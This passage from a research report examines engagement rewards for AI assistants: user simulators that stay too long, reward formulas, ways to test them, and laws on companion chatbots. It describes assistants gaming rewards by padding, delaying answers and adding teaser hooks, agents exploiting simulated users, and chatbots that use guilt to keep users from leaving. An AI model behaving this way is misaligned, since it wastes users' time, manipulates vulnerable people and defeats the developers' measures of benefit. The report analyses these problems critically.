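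*Investigating Assistant Bias in LLM User Simulators Using a Role Vector* (Jeong, Lee and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models can tell when a user will leave by asking them, after every turn of 735 eight-turn WildChat conversations, whether the user would continue. GPT-5.4 picked the right turn in 3.9% of the conversations and Gemini 3 Flash in 10.7%, both below the 12.5% expected from choosing one of the eight turns at random. GPT-5.4 predicted no exit in at least 70% of the conversations, while Gemini often predicted one too early.

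Jeong and colleagues also adjusted a smaller model's internal activity to make it more like a user and less like an assistant. The share of conversations in which it predicted an early exit rose from 48% to 67%, but it hardly got better at predicting which turn users would leave on, and was right only 4.4% of the time.

Simulated users don't always talk for longer than real ones. In Liu and colleagues' comparison, real conversations averaged 7.0 turns. Conversations also averaged 7.0 turns when GPT-4o-mini played a generic user, but only 4.3 when Gemma 3 did, perhaps because simulated users were more easily satisfied. Across 16 subjects, such as travel planning and cybersecurity, however, GPT-4o-mini's average lengths correlated only weakly with the real ones (0.18). The rules also limited how much the overall averages could differ, because no simulator could stop before turn 4 or continue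 past turn 10.

### Training a model on the user's side of the conversation

*Flipping the Dialogue* (Naous, Laban and colleagues, 2025) describes UserLM, a user simulator trained on about 344,000 WildChat conversations. GPT-4o first summarized in general terms what each user wanted. UserLM then learned to write the user's messages, rather than the assistant's replies as in usual training, given the summary and the conversation so far. After the assistant's last reply, it learned to output a special marker that ends the conversation. A three-turn conversation therefore provided three user messages and one end marker as training examples.

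UserLM was tested on a different collection of 8,011 conversations to see whether it stopped where the real user had. The F1 score, given here from 0 to 100, combines the share of predicted exits that were right with the share of real exits that the model predicted. The larger version of UserLM, with 8 billion parameters, scored 63.5. GPT-4o, instructed to play a user, scored 1.4, and GPT-4o-mini scored 15.3. GPT-4o-mini rarely stopped, but when it did, it was usually in the right place.

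UserLM did slightly worse, at 57.0, when the researchers started from a model already trained as an assistant. This supports the idea that assistant training makes a model worse at simulating users. But the drop is small compared with the gap between UserLM and GPT-4o, so training on real exits probably mattered more.

Naous and colleagues then had simulators bring 65 math and programming tasks to a GPT-4o assistant. The assistant solved 74.6% of them when GPT-4o also played the user, but only 57.4% when UserLM did. The researchers had blocked the end marker for this test, so users leaving early cannot explain the lower score with UserLM.

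Most of the drop came from math, where success fell from 85% to 46%. UserLM passed on an average of 76.5% of the facts in each math problem, compared with 97.1% for GPT-4o, and every fact was necessary. The assistant may have failed partly because it never received the whole problem. Real users leave things out too, so the lower figure may be closer to the success rate with real users, but it isn't an estimate of that rate.

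### Comparisons with real people

*Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2026) compared 31 simulators with 451 people who took the place of tau-bench's simulated airline and retail customers in 165 tasks. The agent succeeded 63.6% of the time with people and up to 77.8% with simulators. People were much terser, using three words or fewer in 29% of their messages, compared with 1% for GPT-4o. When the agent had trouble finding a booking, one person just repeated "Wrong reservation", while GPT-4o apologized for not knowing the number and moved on to another request.

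Zhou and colleagues conclude that simulators lack realistic frustration, but one of their measures gives this little support. In a subset of 50 tasks, words expressing emotion or frustration appeared in 1.3% of people's messages and 1.3% of GPT-5-mini's. The people were also study participants who ended the conversation when they thought the task was finished, so we can't infer from the results how soon real customers would have left.

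Simulated users may also overstate how often real users would return. Zhou and colleagues had people and GPT-5.1 rate the same conversations, and GPT-5.1's ratings of willingness to use the agent again were 0.83 points higher than the people's on a five-point scale.

*ConvApparel* (Meshi and Goldman, 2026) describes more than 4,000 conversations in which people shopped for clothes with either a helpful agent or one that Google's researchers designed to frustrate them by misreading requests and searching badly. The people didn't know there were two agents. The researchers then built three simulators and had each one talk to both agents. The one that relied only on instructions stayed unnaturally polite and patient with the bad agent, even though, according to Chen, those instructions told it to quit if it became too annoyed. The other two used real conversations, either as training data or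 as examples to imitate. They showed more frustration and rejected more suggestions, although their data included only conversations with the good agent. A classifier could still identify nearly all the simulated conversations as simulated.

Chen's study is the only one of the three in which people had their own money at stake. It used 2,790 conversations between an AI sales agent and parents who were considering a Chinese matchmaking service for their adult children, 793 of whom paid. Chen gave a simulator the beginning of a real conversation, had it write the parent's next message, and used another model to classify both the real and simulated messages. In one case, the real parent wrote "Busy", while the simulated parent asked "How much?" Among parents who never paid, 25.1% of the real messages showed resistance, compared with 13.5% of the simulated ones. The share that seemed to be considering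 a purchase was 21.9% for real messages and 40.1% for simulated ones.

For parents who did pay, the simulator was closer to reality, though it still raised the share considering a purchase from 33.7% to 46.6%. The study probably understates the problem, because it only compared messages at points where the real parent wrote one, which excludes any point after a parent stopped replying.

### From simulated users to people

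Suh and colleagues tested how the choice of simulator affects the finished assistant. They trained copies of the same small assistant by reinforcement learning, changing only the simulator. One simulator was a language model playing a user, and another was a model fine-tuned on real users' messages in the same way as UserLM. Language models scored the conversations to provide the rewards.

In the table, higher scores are better, and each row uses a different simulator for the test.

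| Simulator in the test | Untrained assistant | Trained with role-playing simulator | Trained with fine-tuned simulator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Role-playing | 68.5 | 88.5 | 88.7 |
| Fine-tuned | 60.9 | 72.9 | 82.5 |

Training an assistant with the role-playing simulator raised its score by 20 points in conversations with that simulator, but by only 12 points with the fine-tuned simulator. The assistant trained with the fine-tuned simulator did well with both. Its lead over an assistant trained with another role-playing simulator grew as conversations with the fine-tuned simulator got longer.

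The researchers then had 283 people work on writing tasks and choose between replies from two assistants at every turn. People preferred the assistant trained with the role-playing simulator to the untrained one 50.6% of the time, which is no better than chance. They preferred the assistant trained with the fine-tuned simulator 58.1% of the time.

These results show that gains with a role-playing simulator may not carry over to people, but they don't isolate the effect of leaving. The simulators also differed in how they phrased requests and how much they revealed. Participants had to complete at least five turns, so the results can't show whether an assistant would have driven them away sooner.

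### What an assistant learns from a user who stays

If a simulated user never leaves, every conversation reaches the turn limit. Conversation length is then the same for an excellent assistant and a useless one, so it doesn't measure satisfaction. Padding and needless questions don't lower the reward unless another part of it penalizes them, because the user is still there when the answer comes.

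A bonus for length is most harmful with a simulator that leaves only once it is satisfied, since the assistant can then earn more by delaying the answer. Suppose a working formula is worth 5 points and each turn earns 1. The assistant can give the formula at once or ask needless questions first. Suppose also that users react to each delay as they would to a broken formula, and leave when they get a working one. The chances of leaving in the earlier table give these average scores:

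| When the assistant gives the formula | Score with people | Score with the simulator |
|---|---|---|
| Turn 1 | 6.0 | 6.0 |
| Turn 2 | 5.8 | 6.9 |
| Turn 3 | 5.1 | 7.7 |
| Turn 10 | 2.8 | 13.3 |

The assistant does best with people by answering at once, but with the simulator it does best by waiting until the turn limit to answer. Raising that limit to 20 turns would raise the best score to about 20.

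Even if simulated users left as real users do, a length bonus could still reward delay. If each turn earned 2 points, an assistant that gave the formula on turn 2 would score 7.6 with real users, compared with 7.0 for giving it at once. A fixed penalty per turn, as in task-oriented dialogue, would discourage delay with both real and simulated users.

Simulated users' excessive patience can distort training even without a length bonus. In Chen's data, real parents seemed to be considering a purchase in 45.3% of their messages after a sales pitch, compared with 75.2% for simulated parents. After a neutral question, the two groups barely differed. Chen didn't train an agent on the simulated responses, but an agent that learned from them would overestimate how well pressure works. Williams and colleagues' experiments showed that agents can learn in training to exploit simulated users who approve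 of bad advice, and they could learn to exploit patient ones too.

### Fine-tuned user models

Training simulators on real conversations has the best evidence so far, but it doesn't solve the problem of when to leave. UserLM sometimes leaves too soon. In an example from *Towards User Simulators That Stay On Task And Still Sound Natural* (Gul, Laban and colleagues, 2026), it stops before asking for everything it was supposed to. In Liu and colleagues' comparison, UserLM matched the spread of real conversation lengths less closely than GPT-4o-mini did, although its lengths varied more realistically between subjects.

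Gul and colleagues trained a successor, UserLM-2.0, with reinforcement learning. Training adds 0.2 to its reward if it ends the conversation after stating all its requirements and subtracts 0.2 if it ends earlier. It is also rewarded for covering the requirements and for being classified as a real user by a detector. By the researchers' criteria, 46.2% of its conversations were usable, compared with 14.1% for the best earlier simulator.

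The penalty makes sense for testing whether an assistant can handle a complicated request, because a simulator that forgets half the request makes the assistant look bad. But it also discourages the simulator from leaving before it has stated the whole request, as a real user might. For example, a user who wants regional totals, a monthly breakdown and a chart may get two broken formulas and leave without mentioning the chart.

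Fine-tuned simulators also depend on which assistants users were talking to in the training data. Suh and colleagues' simulator learned from conversations with GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 in 2023 and 2024. If training taught a new assistant to end every answer with a teaser, the simulator would have few examples of how people react to teasers, and the assistant might exploit the simulator's mistakes. Suh and colleagues suggest starting simulated conversations from the middle of real ones and continuing for only a few turns, so that errors have less time to build up. But the assistant may then not learn the value of a question that helps only much later. They also suggest regularly retraining the simulator on new conversations with people, which brings back some of the data collection that simulation was supposed to avoid.

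### Patience budgets and difficult personas

A developer can also give the simulator a rule for when users leave. In *DEUS* (2021), users have a patience budget that depends on the difficulty of the task. Each turn uses up some of it, and users leave when it runs out or the task is complete. *Simulating and Modeling the Risk of Conversational Search* (2022) has users leave after too many clarifying questions, and counts the conversation as a failure. *Towards Emotion-Aware User Simulator for Task-Oriented Dialogue* (2020) gives users a set chance of leaving whenever their negative emotions outweigh their positive ones.

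Rules like these penalize needless questions, but their effect depends on numbers the developer must choose. The simulated users in *SAPIENT* (2024) become impatient after exactly 15 turns. This is the same as a turn limit, so the assistant has no reason to finish in five turns instead of 14. *Learning to Clarify Underspecified Intents Under Limited Interaction* varies patience at random, and the chance that a question will be the last one the user answers grows with each question. An assistant that asks every question it is allowed gets answers to about two thirds of them on average. Random patience is harder to exploit than a fixed limit, but the researchers chose the setting by judgment instead of estimating it from users' behavior.

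Telling a simulator to be difficult is easier still, but less reliable. Zhou and colleagues instructed GPT-5-mini to reveal information gradually, push back and show frustration after errors. Its messages became less polite, as intended, but expressed frustration less often than without the instructions, and its overall resemblance to people fell from 70.9 to 64.6 on a 100-point index.

Chen told a simulator that it could be uninterested, impatient or unresponsive. Its average level of interest was then about right, but it had become more resistant no matter whom it was playing. It was now too reluctant when playing parents who had paid, and the gap between its errors for buyers and non-buyers barely changed, so the instruction had not made it better at distinguishing the two groups.

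Suh and colleagues trained an assistant with simulated users who had personas, such as an impatient user who wants short answers. On a benchmark of real requests, this assistant beat the untrained one 61.3% of the time, compared with 55.4% for an assistant trained with a basic role-playing simulator. Most of that improvement came from also starting each conversation with a real user's message. That change alone reached 59.9%, and the further gain from personas was too small to distinguish from chance.

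### Calibrating simulators to real exits

A developer with access to logs could estimate how likely a user is to leave from when real users left. A separate program could then use this estimate to decide after each reply whether the simulated user stays, and the language model would write another message only if the user does. Chen similarly suggests using an external model of the customer's willingness to limit how cooperative the simulator can be.

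Matching the average conversation length wouldn't be enough, as GPT-4o-mini's 7.0 turns show. The developer should compare the share of users who remain after each turn, separately for different tasks and for successful and failed conversations. Chen's instructed simulator would have passed a check on averages even though it made buyers too reluctant.

Logs also can't show how users would respond to a habit the assistant doesn't yet have. Meshi and Goldman's method of training a simulator on one agent and testing it on a much worse one is a good check for this. To test hooks, a developer could randomly add closing teasers to a small share of live conversations, measure the change in users' chance of leaving, and see whether a simulator built from the other conversations predicts it. The test would expose some users to teasers, so it should be brief.

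Even if a simulator accurately reproduced when people leave, training would still need a separate measure of whether they got what they wanted.

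## Ways to use length and return data in an assistant's objective

A developer who can reliably measure whether users got what they wanted could reward that alone. Such measures are often missing or weak, while length and return data exist for every user. The table compares six ways to use or avoid these data in a conversation-level reward, which scores a whole conversation instead of a single reply. *S* is a score for the user's success and *T* is the number of turns.

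| Design | Rule | What it fixes | How training can exploit it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leave engagement out | *R* = *S* | Hooks and delays earn nothing | Padding is free, and replies can fool the measure of success |
| Penalize turns or tokens | *R* = *S* − *c* × *T*, or the same with tokens | Padding, hooks and delays cost something | The assistant gives up early or skips useful questions |
| Let the task set the sign | *R* = *S* + *s* × *T*, with *s* negative for lookups and positive for open-ended projects | Lookups and drafts no longer share one weight | The assistant steers users toward tasks where length pays |
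| Count only progress | *R* = *S* + *b* × (turns that advance the task) | Repairs and chatter earn nothing | The assistant splits one answer into many steps |
| Use length as an alarm | *R* = *S*, and people review unusually long conversations | Someone looks at long failures | The assistant stays just under the limit, if reviews affect training |
| Use length as a filter | *R* = *S*, and length helps decide which conversations to train on | Length has a weaker influence | Habits that are common in the selected conversations spread |

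Engagement can still influence the product even if the reward leaves it out. If *S* comes from users' ratings, it can favor flattery, and the developer may still choose between finished models based on how often users return.

### CollabLLM

Wu, Galley and colleagues (2025), in *CollabLLM*, trained a small assistant with a reward that combines a token penalty and an engagement term:

*R* = task score − min(λ × tokens, 1) + engagement score.

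The task score compares the final result with a reference solution. λ is the penalty for each token that the user reads or writes. For the engagement score, a language model rates, from 0 to 1, how interactive the conversation was, so adding turns doesn't raise the score by itself. The researchers scored each reply by having a simulated user continue the conversation for a few turns, several times, and averaging the rewards. A clarifying question could therefore score well if it led to a better answer two turns later.

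The best version of CollabLLM reached 16.5% accuracy on hard math problems, compared with 12.5% for the same model instructed to ask questions, and used 18% fewer tokens. In a study where 201 people wrote documents with an assistant, CollabLLM raised satisfaction by 17.6% and reduced the time they spent by 10.4%. Every participant had to complete at least eight turns, so the study doesn't show whether anyone would have preferred to stop sooner.

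Training also led the model to ask more needless questions. On a separate test, the trained model asked for clarification on 53% of ambiguous questions, up from 16%, but also on about 28% of clear questions, up from 10%. Some participants complained that it asked for information they had already given.

The formula has two weak points. Wu and colleagues capped the penalty at 1 to keep it in balance with the other terms, so tokens beyond the cap don't reduce the reward any further. If λ were 0.0005, an assistant could pad after 2,000 tokens with no added penalty. The engagement score can also offset failure, because a lively conversation with a wrong answer can receive as much reward as a dull one of the same length with a correct answer.

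### The six conversations under three rules

The next table shows how the three rules score the spreadsheet conversations. All three give 20 points if the original formula ends up working. The second rule also adds a point per turn in open-ended conversations and subtracts one per turn in lookups, using a classifier that labels each conversation based on all of its turns. The third adds a point for each turn that advances something the user asked for.

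| Conversation | Success only | Sign set by the task | Progress only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extension | 20 | 28 | 28 |
| Repair | 20 | 12 | 21 |
| Hook | 20 | 28 | 21 |
| Drift | 20 | 28 | 21 |
| Solved | 20 | 19 | 21 |
| Abandoned | 0 | −1 | 0 |

An objective that rewards only success scores the abandoned conversation lower than the other five, which all score the same. It doesn't reward hooks, but it also doesn't penalize the assistant for making the user in the repair conversation wait seven extra turns.

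Letting the task determine whether length raises or lowers the score produces the worst errors here. The classifier mistakes the series of tricks for a spreadsheet lesson and the drift conversation for companionship, so each scores nine points more than the solved conversation. Classifying from the user's first message alone would remove the incentive to turn a solved conversation into one of these, because all six conversations begin with the same lookup. But the extension conversation would then score 12, less than the solved one.

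Counting progress gives the right conversation the highest score if the judge is strict. A lenient judge might count every trick as progress because the user asked for it, which would raise the hook conversation to 28. Splitting the formula over five turns would also raise its score, from 21 to 25. A developer can avoid this by crediting completed requests instead of turns. If the developer also subtracts a penalty for each turn, as in task-oriented dialogue, the extension conversation ranks first, the solved one second and the abandoned one last, with repair, hook and drift tied in between. That order seems right except perhaps for drift, since none of these rules measures whether the talk helped a lonely user. All of the rules also depend on someone checking the formula.

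### Alarms and filters

An alarm works best with a separate limit for each kind of task, such as the length that only 5% of lookups exceed. Suppose 10% of 100,000 lookups go wrong, but 40% of the longest 5,000 do. Reviewing 500 of those 5,000 would find about 200 failures, compared with about 50 in a random sample of 500 lookups. But the alarm would miss 8,000 of the 10,000 failures, including every one in which the user left after one useless answer, so the developer should review some short conversations too.

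Because the alarm doesn't change the reward, training doesn't directly push the assistant to evade it. That changes if reviewers' verdicts become penalties, since the assistant could then avoid review by writing longer replies or ending conversations early.

The effect of a filter depends on how much it removes. If a habit has a correlation of 0.5 with length and both follow a bell curve, training only on the longer half of conversations raises the habit by about 0.4 standard deviations, while discarding the longest 5% lowers it by about 0.05. A developer can therefore remove stuck or repetitive sessions with little side effect, but repeatedly selecting for length will produce much of what a length reward would. Meta used continuation to rank training replies but not directly in reinforcement learning, which falls between these two cases.

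### Evidence that can settle the sign

A developer can test whether length should have a positive or negative weight before adding it to the objective. The cheapest test is to ask a random sample of users, a day or a week later, whether their time with the assistant was well spent. By then they may have found mistakes in its work, such as a spreadsheet formula that leaves out a region. To distinguish a version that 75% of users endorse from one that 70% endorse, the developer needs about 1,250 answers per version, at the usual 5% significance level and 80% power. If one person in 20 responds, that means sending 25,000 invitations per version.

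People who respond may differ from those who don't, and someone who never noticed an error will still report being satisfied. A dependent user may also sincerely say the time was well spent. Unless the developer assigned the versions at random, the answers show only how value and length are correlated, as in the earlier example of lookups and drafts. Predicting the missing answers, as YouTube does, adds another source of error.

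Developers can also classify how conversations end, for example with thanks, a repeated complaint or an interruption. This covers far more conversations than a survey, but people must read and label enough private conversations to check the classifier. Conversations where the user leaves without comment are hard to classify unless the developer also has data on what happened next, such as whether the user copied a formula the assistant gave or asked for it again the next morning.

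A classifier can also label a conversation successful just because it ended cheerfully. Suppose 60% of users leave satisfied, and the classifier labels 90% of them as satisfied, along with 30% of dissatisfied users. It will report 66% satisfaction. If a new version of the assistant is more flattering and the classifier now mislabels half of the dissatisfied users, the reported figure rises to 74%, even though the true figure is still 60%.

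An experiment that removes hooks (closing teasers and offers) provides more direct evidence. The developer deletes them from replies to a random group of users, then compares those users' results and return visits with everyone else's. Unlike adding teasers, this exposes nobody to more of them. The developer has to randomize by user rather than by conversation, because if someone sees hooks in only some conversations, their return visits can't be clearly attributed to conversations with or without hooks.

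| Results without hooks | Return visits without hooks | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Same | Same | The hooks only added turns |
| Same | Fewer | The hooks brought people back without helping them |
| Worse | Fewer | Some of the hooks offered useful help |
| Better | More | The hooks wasted people's time and drove some of them away |

Removing the hooks loses some engagement, or some help if the hooks turn out to be useful. The experiment needs a measure of results, since return visits alone can't distinguish the second row from the third. It also tests only the hooks removed. Conversations could still be long because of errors, and a test of a few weeks won't detect dependence that takes months to develop.

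Long holdout tests address that last problem. For a year or more, the developer keeps a random group of users on a version trained without the engagement term. The test has to be long because early effects can reverse. In Facebook's two-year comparison, an early gain in activity later became a loss. Detecting a one-percentage-point difference in a retention rate of about 50% takes roughly 39,000 users in each group. The developer also has to maintain a second model and may have to withhold improvements from the holdout group if it can't separate them from the engagement term.

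After a year the two versions may differ in many ways, which makes it harder to tell what caused any difference in results. Users may also move between accounts or influence one another. The developer must also survey people in both groups, including those who quit, to learn whether the engagement term was good for users and not just for the company.

### Companionship and play

Rewarding engagement is easiest to defend for entertainment, such as an adventure story played with a chatbot, where the user has no answer to verify. The enjoyment happens during the conversation, so a good story will often be a long one. A penalty on turns would cut it short, and paid raters may have different tastes from the people who play. Adults also choose novels and games that are hard to put down, and few people think their makers have wronged them.

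Chatbots can also offer more than entertainment. Anthropic writes that an understanding assistant can improve people's moods and lives. Economic Information Daily's *New Regulations on the Administration of Anthropomorphic AI Interaction Services Take Effect* (2026) explains that the Chinese rules on human-like chatbots encourage companionship services for the elderly but forbid inducing emotional dependency. If a person with other friends and interests keeps returning for months, that is some evidence that the chatbot's company is worth having.

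The opposing argument is that a companion chatbot, unlike a novel finished before anyone reads it, can adapt to each person's reasons for staying, including guilt and loneliness. A length reward gives the same credit for a gripping plot as for a character who begs the user not to leave. It also gives the most credit for longer conversations with people who already find it hard to stop. A broken formula eventually becomes obvious, but a companion that replaces someone's friends can produce the same engagement numbers as one that helps them make friends.

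*New York Told Chatbots to Stop Pretending to Care* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that a memo by the sponsor of a New York bill describes this danger for children. The memo refers to chatbots that simulate sadness when young users abandon them, using guilt to keep them talking.

These objections rule out maximizing engagement, but not every use of it. The disagreement depends largely on whether the developer has another measure of benefit. Players of a story with chapters can say the next day whether they enjoyed it, and the chapters give them natural places to stop. An AI companion has no such endings, and the people most attached to it may be the least able to judge whether it helps them.

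As a compromise, a developer could count only sessions that users later call well spent, and cap the number of turns that count for each person per day. With a cap of ten, persuading someone who already sends 50 messages a day to send 60 would add no reward. However, the assistant would still be rewarded for using hooks to get more messages from people below the cap. The compromise also wouldn't help a user who approves of a companion that is isolating them, so the developer would also need to track changes in users' loneliness and contact with other people.

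### Developers' written principles

OpenAI's Model Spec, which describes how its models should behave, has a section called "No other objectives". *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (OpenAI, 2026) describes this section as a commitment to optimize replies for user benefit and not for revenue or "non-beneficial time-on-site". The word "non-beneficial" leaves room to reward time that helps users, so the commitment depends on how well the company can distinguish that time from time that doesn't help them. An October 2025 revision of the Model Spec added a section that discourages isolation and emotional reliance on the assistant.

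Outsiders can't easily verify the commitment. OpenAI published tests for the Spec in March 2026, but they test how models behave, and a model can pass them whatever its training reward was. The Spec also covers the model rather than the whole product, so features such as suggested messages may fall outside it. OpenAI also says its models don't yet fully follow the Spec.

*Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) sets out the values that Anthropic wants its model Claude to have, and the company also uses it in training. Unlike media optimized for attention, Claude is meant to be engaging only in the way a trusted friend is, so that people return to it for "real positive value" and not out of compulsion. If a person relies on Claude for emotional support, Claude should provide it while showing that it cares about the person's other sources of support. Reliance is also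 a concern when someone has said they want to improve their own skills. An assistant that follows this would just give a busy manager a sales formula but would explain it to a user who wants to learn.

The comparison with a friend gives a clear standard for return visits but no way to measure whether an assistant meets it, because logs don't record whether a user came back out of compulsion. Neither document gives a formula for the training reward or rules out using return visits to choose between models.

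### Laws on long sessions and engagement techniques

California's first law on companion chatbots, *Senate Bill No. 243* (2025), has been in force since January 1, 2026. Operators must remind users they know are minors, at least every three hours, to take a break and that the chatbot isn't human. Anyone injured by a violation can sue for actual damages or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater. According to the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 243 (Padilla)*, an earlier draft would also have required operators to take reasonable steps to keep chatbots from giving unpredictable rewards or encouraging more engagement. The legislature dropped both provisions.

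A second California law, known as Adam's Law, will replace the reminder with stricter limits. By default, it limits children to one hour per session and two hours per day with an operator's chatbots, and turns off push notifications and memory of earlier conversations (text reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 1119*, 2026). Only a parent can change these settings. Operators must also take reasonable measures to stop a chatbot from discouraging breaks, suggesting that the child needs to return frequently, or giving excessive praise.

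The governor signed Adam's Law on September 10, 2026. It takes effect on January 1, 2027, but most of the new duties begin on July 1 (Eichen and Leong, *Adam's Law*, 2026). Because the law repeals the three-hour reminder on January 1, California appears to have no break reminder for minors in the first half of 2027. Both laws cover any chatbot that can meet a user's social needs, which probably includes some general assistants.

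Other states have written similar laws. Tobey, Carr and Atleson (2026) counted twelve states with laws on companion chatbots by September, nine of which had laws due to take effect in 2027 (*What 12 State 'Companion Bot' Laws Demand of AI Providers*). Washington State Legislature's *Engrossed Substitute House Bill 2225* (2026) is among the most specific about engagement. It requires reasonable measures against "manipulative engagement techniques" toward minors, such as simulating loneliness or guilt when the user wants to leave, or prompting them to return for companionship. Hunton confirms that the state enacted the bill, which also requires reminders that the chatbot isn't human, given every hour to minors and every three hours to adults.

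New York's governor signed a broader law on October 28, as Bot Mutiny's *New York Bans Unsafe AI Chatbot Features for Minors* (2026) reports. From January 1, 2027, it will apply to minors and to anyone whose age the operator hasn't checked. New York State Senate's *S. 9051--B* (2026) prohibits flattery, claims of a personal relationship and the use of personal matters that the user mentioned more than twelve hours earlier. Outputs that optimize engagement are prohibited only if they override the chatbot's safety guardrails. Each violation can cost up to $25,000.

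China's rules, in force since July 15, 2026, protect adults as well. According to Latham & Watkins' *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services* (2026), providers must not design services to induce addiction, and must end a session promptly when the user asks, without using further interaction to obstruct the exit. The exit requirement would cover the appeals that companion apps make when users say goodbye. Providers must also send a reminder to users who show signs of dependence for every two hours of continuous use. The rules exclude work assistants and other services without ongoing emotional interaction.

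Critics object to both the wording and the scope of the American laws. Reason Foundation's *Washington’s companion chatbot bill leaves important details open-ended* (2026) called the bill's definitions and requirements vague. Business Council of New York State's *S.9051 (Gonzalez) / A.10379A (Bores)* argued that the New York bill would prohibit standard, beneficial behavior in products such as tutoring tools and coding assistants. The enacted version exempts research and technical tools only if they can't respond on other topics, so the objection still applies to a general assistant that helps with spreadsheets. Ambrose's *How Policymakers Should (and Shouldn’t) Address Chatbot Safety for Children* (2026) favored parental controls and safeguards against documented harms over broad restrictions that could cut children off from useful tools.

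These laws mostly regulate what chatbots write and how long sessions last. None of the provisions described here mentions the training reward, though China's ban on designing for addiction comes closest. Washington's list covers only techniques that prolong an emotional relationship, so a teaser about "one more trick" for a spreadsheet would probably remain legal there. The same teaser would break New York's engagement rule only if it overrode a safety guardrail.

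Time limits will also affect the data developers train on. If a one-hour limit cuts off a child who wanted to continue, the log records an ending, and a method such as Chai's would label the last replies as unengaging. Developers who train on endings would need to exclude these forced ones.
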